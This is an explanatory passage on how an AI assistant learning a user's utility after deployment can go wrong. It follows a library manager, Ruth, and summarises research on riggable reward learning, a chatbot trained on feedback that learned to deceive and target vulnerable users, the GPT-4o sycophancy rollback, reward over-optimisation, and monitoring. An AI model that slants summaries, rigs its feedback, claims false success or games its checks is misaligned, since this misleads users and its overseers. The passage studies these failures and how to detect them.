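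6. **Rank what remains.** It includes doing nothing, provided that this also breaks no rule.
7. **Get approval.** Ruth sees the expected outcome, how close the goal comes to each limit, who else benefits, and the best goal that a limit excluded.
8. **Check again just before acting.** If a member of staff has fallen ill and the forecast has risen from 15 hours to 25, Ruth's earlier approval no longer covers the plan. The assistant stops and returns to the third step.

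## Continuing to learn after deployment

By the end of its first year, Ruth's assistant has carried out dozens of goals and has learned nearly everything new about her from their outcomes. It selected those goals using its learned utility function, so an error in that function can distort the evidence that would have corrected it.

### Data the system produces itself

The assistant observes outcomes only for goals that it proposed and Ruth accepted. Suppose it estimates the utility of a monthly local-history evening at 0.8 and of a monthly homework club at −0.2, when the true utility of both is 0.3. It proposes the history evening, sees a less useful result than it predicted and lowers its estimate. It never proposes the homework club, because doing nothing scores higher, so its estimate for the club stays at −0.2.

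Outcome feedback tends to correct overestimates of a goal's value but not underestimates, because the assistant sees no outcomes for the goals it drops. Its record can therefore look good after a year even if it has wrongly dropped some goals.

One remedy is to propose an occasional trial of a goal with a low but uncertain estimate. If the estimate for the homework club is right, a month's trial loses 0.2. If the club is really worth 0.3 a month, running it for a year afterwards gains 3.6, so the trial is worthwhile if the chance of that is more than about 5%. Ruth should know that it is a trial, since she may judge it differently.

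The assistant can also affect the feedback. Ruth rates each month after reading the assistant's summary of it. The assistant could get a better rating by managing the month better, or by writing a summary that opens with the visitor figures and leaves the overtime for the last page. Even if the assistant doesn't intend to mislead her, training on the ratings will make flattering summaries more common if they happen to precede good ratings.

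### Learning that a system can influence or rig

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, define when this kind of learning is safe. They describe a learning process as a rule that gives the probability of each reward function R after a history h of everything the system did and saw:

P(R | h)

The history includes the system's own actions, so those actions may affect which reward function it ends up with. The paper defines two safeguards:

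- A process is uninfluenceable if facts about the world determine the reward function. The system's actions can reveal the reward function but cannot change it.
- A process is unriggable if the system's actions cannot change the reward function it will learn on average. Otherwise it is riggable.

One example is a child who asks one parent which career to aim for and adopts the answer. Banking is the easier aim, so the child will score 10 if the parent says "banker" and 1 if the parent says "doctor".

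| What the parents would say | What the choice of parent does | Kind of process |
|---|---|---|
| They agree, but the child doesn't know on which career | Nothing, since either parent reveals the same answer | Uninfluenceable |
| Each is equally likely to say either, independently of the other | It can change the answer but not the odds | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother says "banker" and the father says "doctor", and the child knows this | It determines the answer | Riggable |

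In the riggable case, a child who wants a high score asks the mother and learns nothing. Suppose that reaching the mother lowers the score by 1 point whichever career is right. Asking her then gives 9 instead of 10 if the child should be a banker, and 0 instead of 1 if the child should be a doctor, so it is worse under both reward functions. The child still asks her, because a final score of 9 is better than the 1 the child would get by asking the father.

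An unriggable process can also go wrong. Armstrong and colleagues imagine a chess program that will play white or black depending on a coin toss and gets a reward for winning. Before the toss, it can swap the two reward functions so that it gets the reward when its opponent wins. The chance of ending up with each reward function is still 50%, so the process is unriggable. But the program will make the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning.

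Ruth's assistant could rig its learning by choosing when to ask for her opinion. Suppose she praises evening events the morning after a full house but complains about them when planning the rota. If evening events are easy to organise, an assistant that maximises its eventual score will ask the morning after a full house.

Armstrong and colleagues propose a counterfactual remedy that makes any learning process uninfluenceable. The system pursues the reward function it would have learned by following a fixed default policy, whatever it actually did. Ruth's assistant can't know exactly what she would have said under that policy. It can come closer by fixing the date, wording and figures of each review before it acts, which leaves it fewer ways to steer her answer.

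### Chatbots trained on users' approval

The child in the example plans ahead. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a model would learn similar strategies by trial and error during ordinary training. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chatbot that already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users simulated by other language models, which gave it a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, and the researchers then trained it to produce more of the well-rated answers. The experiments covered four settings with 28 variations, and about 128,000 different starting points for conversations.

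| Setting | Why bad behaviour won approval | What the chatbot learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style conversations | Users wanted support for a harmful habit | Encourage the habit |
| Booking travel | Users could not see that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk users out of the trip |
| Advice about a risky action | Users who went ahead had a good experience at first | Leave out the risks |
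| Political questions | Users liked agreement | Agree strongly, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The researchers then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users would reward the chatbot for encouraging a harmful habit. The chatbot learned to recognise those users from details of their character and past, and it encouraged the habit in them while giving everyone else suitable advice. It scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a developer who relied on those tests would have missed the problem.

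The remedies they tried worked only partly. Adding safety examples improved the test scores but had little effect on the harm, even when these examples made up 75% of the training data. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming false successes, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from travelling instead, which is harder to detect. Reading the chatbot's written reasoning might not have helped much either, because the chatbot almost always justified its harmful advice there as good for the user.

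This was an early result, mostly from one small model, although models with up to 27 billion parameters behaved similarly. The experiment had no real users, and the researchers deliberately set up feedback that rewarded bad behaviour. They describe the setting with risky actions as unrealistic. The experiment shows that a model can learn through training to find and target vulnerable users if they exist, but it doesn't show how common they are. The ratings in Sharma and colleagues' study of Claude suggest that real users sometimes reward similar behaviour.

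Later work suggests that the kind of bad behaviour depends on what the feedback rewards. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small chatbots using two learned reward models, neither of which checked facts. One gave higher scores to confident details, and the chatbots trained on it invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97–100% of tests, up from 83–95%. The other gave higher scores to answers that looked diligent, and the chatbots trained on it left 67% and 98% of factual questions unanswered, typically explaining how to look the answer up instead. Sycophancy was common before training and didn't increase, because neither reward model scored it higher. The simulated users in the earlier study did reward agreement, which probably explains the difference.

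### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update four days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, covering qualities such as correctness and safety. The update added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI considers these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but it acknowledges that users can favour agreeable answers. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

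This explanation was OpenAI's early assessment of its own update. The update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI did not report an experiment that separated the effect of the ratings from the effects of the other changes, so the case is evidence that the ratings contributed but doesn't show how much.

The tests before release had a similar weakness. The model did well on OpenAI's standard evaluations, but none of them measured sycophancy specifically. The small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, but a trial that measures approval cannot show whether a model has become more helpful or only better at winning approval. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' reactions, and later called this the wrong decision.

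OpenAI admitted in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and planned to give long-term satisfaction much more weight. It later promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials go well. Long-term satisfaction has the advantages of hindsight feedback, but someone whose judgement has been changed by a chatbot may still be satisfied months later.

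### Pushing the learned utility too far

A system can also do harm without influencing anyone, by searching too hard for whatever scores highly on its learned utility function. This is over-optimisation, where the learned utility keeps rising while the true utility falls.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured how overoptimization develops. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they treated the scores of one large reward model as the truth. They trained smaller reward models on its comparisons, then optimised a chatbot's answers for the smaller models' scores. The large model's score rose at first and later fell.

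They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, which is a measure of how far the chatbot's answers have moved from its original ones. They tested two methods. In best-of-n sampling, a program generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest learned score. The KL divergence is then log n − (n − 1)/n, and the true score R followed

R = d × (α − β × d)

With reinforcement learning, it followed

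R = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α determines how fast the true score rises at first, and β determines how quickly that rise slows and reverses with further optimisation. Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25 in the formula for best-of-n. The true score peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 150 answers. Choosing the best of 22,000 increases d to 3 and lowers the true score to 0.75, although the chosen answer has a higher learned score.

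Random error explains part of the gap between the two scores. If the learned score is the true score plus independent noise with the same variance, only half of the apparent gain is real. But Gao and colleagues show that normally distributed noise like this can't make the true score fall. The true score falls only when the search reaches cases where the two scores move in opposite directions. Ruth's assistant reached such a case when it gave a utility of 4 to a month with 300 hours of overtime, which she would have rated at −20.

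Larger reward models and more data both helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Ruth's assistant needs far fewer comparisons because it fits only two weights. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot had about the same effect as stopping early, and it didn't raise the true score at any given distance from that chatbot.

#### What later work has changed

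The problem can occur without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a chatbot directly on people's comparisons. The problem can also occur without further training. *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) studies robot controllers that search for high-scoring actions while running, much as Ruth's assistant searches for goals.

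The true score also doesn't always fall. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, which penalised large departures from the original chatbot, it levelled off instead. They measured the share of the learned score's improvement that had no matching gain in true quality:

1 − (gain in true score / gain in learned score)

By the end of training this was between 41% and 66%. In one run, the true score stopped improving after 370 of 600 steps, and nearly all the later gain in the learned score reflected no real improvement. A flat true score can still hide new faults, since these chatbots learned to invent details or avoid questions.

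How far a system can safely optimise depends on how much feedback it has. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from 100 comparisons to 10,000 doubles log M, so it increases the achievable gain by a factor of only about 1.4. The formula also implies that K should grow in step with log M. For best-of-n, K is close to log n − 1, so the number of candidates the assistant considers can grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. The formula fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, but a large reward model supplied those comparisons, and Aouad and colleagues have not yet tested the formula with people.

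Accuracy before deployment also does not reliably predict what happens during optimisation. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained story-writing chatbots using two types of AI judge. One type reasoned in writing before each verdict and was more accurate on a fixed set of stories. The other gave only a verdict, but the chatbots trained with it wrote better stories in seven of eight matched comparisons. One chatbot trained with a reasoning judge reached a rating of 803 and then fell to 501. The ratings came from a third AI model, and a limited check with a different one was inconclusive. Ruth's assistant should therefore repeat its tests on the goals it currently proposes, since they may be quite different from those it proposed a year ago.

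#### When the true score is known exactly

Most of these studies treat one model's judgments as the correct answers. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using a task whose answers can be computed. A language model had to explain why a security rule allowed or blocked an action. There were only 124,416 possible situations, so a program could work out exactly which reasons mattered in each.

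The researchers trained the model with several flawed scoring programs, or verifiers. One checked whether the listed reasons were enough to justify the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to pad its answers, in one case listing eight reasons when only three mattered. Its score from this verifier reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training with the exact score raised the true score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

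Before training, the researchers measured how often each verifier preferred the worse of two answers and whether it scored answers too high or too low overall. Among verifiers with the same rate of wrong preferences, those that scored too high did 2.3 times as much damage as those that scored too low. In repeat experiments with different software and models, scoring too high again did more damage, but the ratio was too uncertain to confirm its size. The flawed verifier did some damage in all 10 repeat runs, and the damage was statistically clear in seven, but it was much smaller than in the original runs. All the models were small, with about 4 billion parameters.

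The result favours caution about goals unlike any that Ruth has experienced, because the search tends to pick goals whose utility is overestimated. But when a system learns from its own proposals, underestimates persist, because it doesn't propose those goals and so gets no feedback on them. An assistant that scores unfamiliar goals low therefore needs to try some of them occasionally, or it will gradually stop proposing anything new.

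Updating the learned utility with new feedback also helps. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to score apologies highly. The chatbot exploited this until training collapsed. The paper's remedy is to adjust the reward model as the chatbot changes. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeated retraining on new human feedback slows over-optimisation, but that each round helps less than the one before.

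### When the preferences themselves change

Ruth may also come to want different things. *ACCORD* (2026), a test of AI agents for shopping and travel planning, covers four ways in which preferences can emerge or shift during a conversation:

- The user has a firm preference but hasn't mentioned it, such as a shoe size.
- The user has a preference but would accept something else.
- The user wants something unavailable and has to settle for an alternative.
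- The user forms a preference only after the agent mentions something. For example, they may not know that they want carbon-fibre plates in their running shoes until they hear of a pair that has them.

Five language models each attempted 100 shopping tasks and 100 travel tasks, with another model playing the user. The best, Claude Sonnet 4.5, satisfied every preference in at most 29.1% of shopping tasks and 21% of travel tasks. In shopping, the models scored 0.71 to 0.84 out of 1 on firm preferences that users hadn't mentioned, but only 0.09 to 0.30 on preferences that the agent had to trigger. Prompting the models to consider their uncertainty made no consistent difference. Newer models may do better.

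When an assistant proposes goals, a triggered preference can look like the result of manipulation, because either way Ruth wants something only after the assistant has mentioned it. ACCORD avoids this problem by specifying each triggered preference before the conversation starts, so an agent gets credit only for revealing it. But ACCORD covers only single conversations with simulated users, so it can't show how to recognise a change over several months.

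Suppose Ruth has usually preferred quieter months to busier ones with more overtime, but this month she chooses the busier one. Her choice has at least four possible explanations.

| Explanation | What the assistant would expect to see | How it can check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Her next answers return to the old pattern | Ask about similar pairs on other days |
| A change in circumstances | Her answers differ only when that circumstance is present | Ask what is different, and add it as a feature |
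| A real change in preference | Her answers change consistently, including about outcomes the assistant had no part in | Compare answers from several weeks and sources |
| The assistant's influence | Her answers change mainly after its summaries, and towards goals it finds easy to achieve | Show the same figures in a fixed format, without its case for the goal |

A few more answers can usually rule out noise. Suppose she would choose the quieter month 88% of the time under her old preferences and 12% of the time if they had reversed, and the assistant assigns a 5% probability to a reversal. If she chooses the busier month once, that probability rises to 28%. If she makes three such choices in a row, from different pairs with the same gap in utility, it rises to 95%.

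Influence is harder to separate from a real change, since a real change can begin with something the assistant told her. If the assistant told her, correctly, that the children who came to evening events went on to borrow more books, her new preference is better informed. If it left out the overtime, the preference may disappear once she sees the full figures. The assistant can therefore give her the omitted facts and ask again. It can also have someone who doesn't use the assistant, such as the manager of a similar library, ask her. None of these studies tested such checks over months with real people, so the assistant should keep the old utility function alongside the new one until later outcomes support the change.

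### What to monitor

The main warning signs appear when the assistant compares quick reactions with later ones. In an invented example, the assistant made 40 proposals in each of two quarters, and Ruth later reviewed 20 of the ones she had accepted each quarter.

| Measure | January to March | October to December |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals accepted | 20 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Outcomes she would rather have avoided | 2 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
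| Immediate and delayed ratings that disagreed | 3 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Effective number of kinds of goals | 4.0 | 1.4 |

Regret has tripled, so the assistant may have become better at getting its proposals accepted than at choosing goals. Someone who saw only the acceptance rate would conclude that the assistant had improved. The increase in regret is unlikely to be due to chance, because if the long-run rate were still 10%, six or more cases in 20 would occur only about 1% of the time.

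If Ruth approves of a goal in her immediate rating but regrets it in her delayed one, the assistant may be promising too much in its proposals. If she is doubtful at first but pleased later, the assistant may be explaining good goals badly, and training it on her first reactions would teach it to stop proposing those goals.

The last row measures variety. If pₖ is the share of proposals of kind k, the effective number of kinds is 1 / Σpₖ². In the first quarter, the assistant proposed four kinds of goals equally often, which gives 4. In the last quarter, 34 of its 40 proposals were for evening events and two were for each of the other three kinds, which gives 1.4. The assistant may have learned that Ruth likes evening events. A few trial proposals of the other kinds would show whether it was right to propose them less often.

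The assistant should not choose which outcomes Ruth reviews, because it could learn to pick the flattering ones. Wang and colleagues provide some evidence for frequent random checks. During training, they sometimes replaced the learned score with the true one and imposed a penalty if the learned score had been much too high. Checking 20% of answers with mild penalties worked better than checking 2% with severe ones when the expected penalty was the same. Random checks were as effective per check as checks triggered by suspicious scores. The chatbots also showed an early sign of learning to stay just below the threshold that triggered a check.

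Averages can also hide harm to a few people, as they did when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A company whose assistant serves thousands of people should look for small groups with high regret and have people read a sample of the conversations that received the most approval.

### When to stop, go back or retrain

Ruth or the developer should set the limits for each measure in advance, in a place the assistant can't edit. Otherwise they may ignore a warning because the acceptance figures are good, as OpenAI did with its expert testers' warning.

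The assistant should stop proposing goals if regret passes its limit, if the delayed reviews stop arriving, or if there are signs that it is shaping Ruth's answers. It can still carry out requests she makes herself, subject to the usual checks. Little is lost by stopping, because nobody could interpret the feedback from further proposals.

If the trouble began after an update, the quickest repair is to go back to the last version that did well in delayed reviews. OpenAI returned to the earlier GPT-4o in about 24 hours. The developer of Ruth's assistant can do this only if it has saved the assistant's learned utility, outcome model, notes about her and instructions together. If the newer notes stay in place, the old version may pick up the same mistakes from them. Going back also doesn't undo any change in Ruth's judgement, so her next few reviews should use the fixed format.

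Retraining is the better choice if Ruth's preferences have really changed, or if the errors involve something the utility function leaves out. The developer should exclude ratings she gave after reading slanted summaries, but can keep her comparisons of finished outcomes if she saw complete figures. The new version has to pass the same tests as the original, plus new ones based on the goals that went wrong. Until enough delayed reviews have come in to compare it with the version it replaced, it should propose only goals that Ruth can easily reverse.
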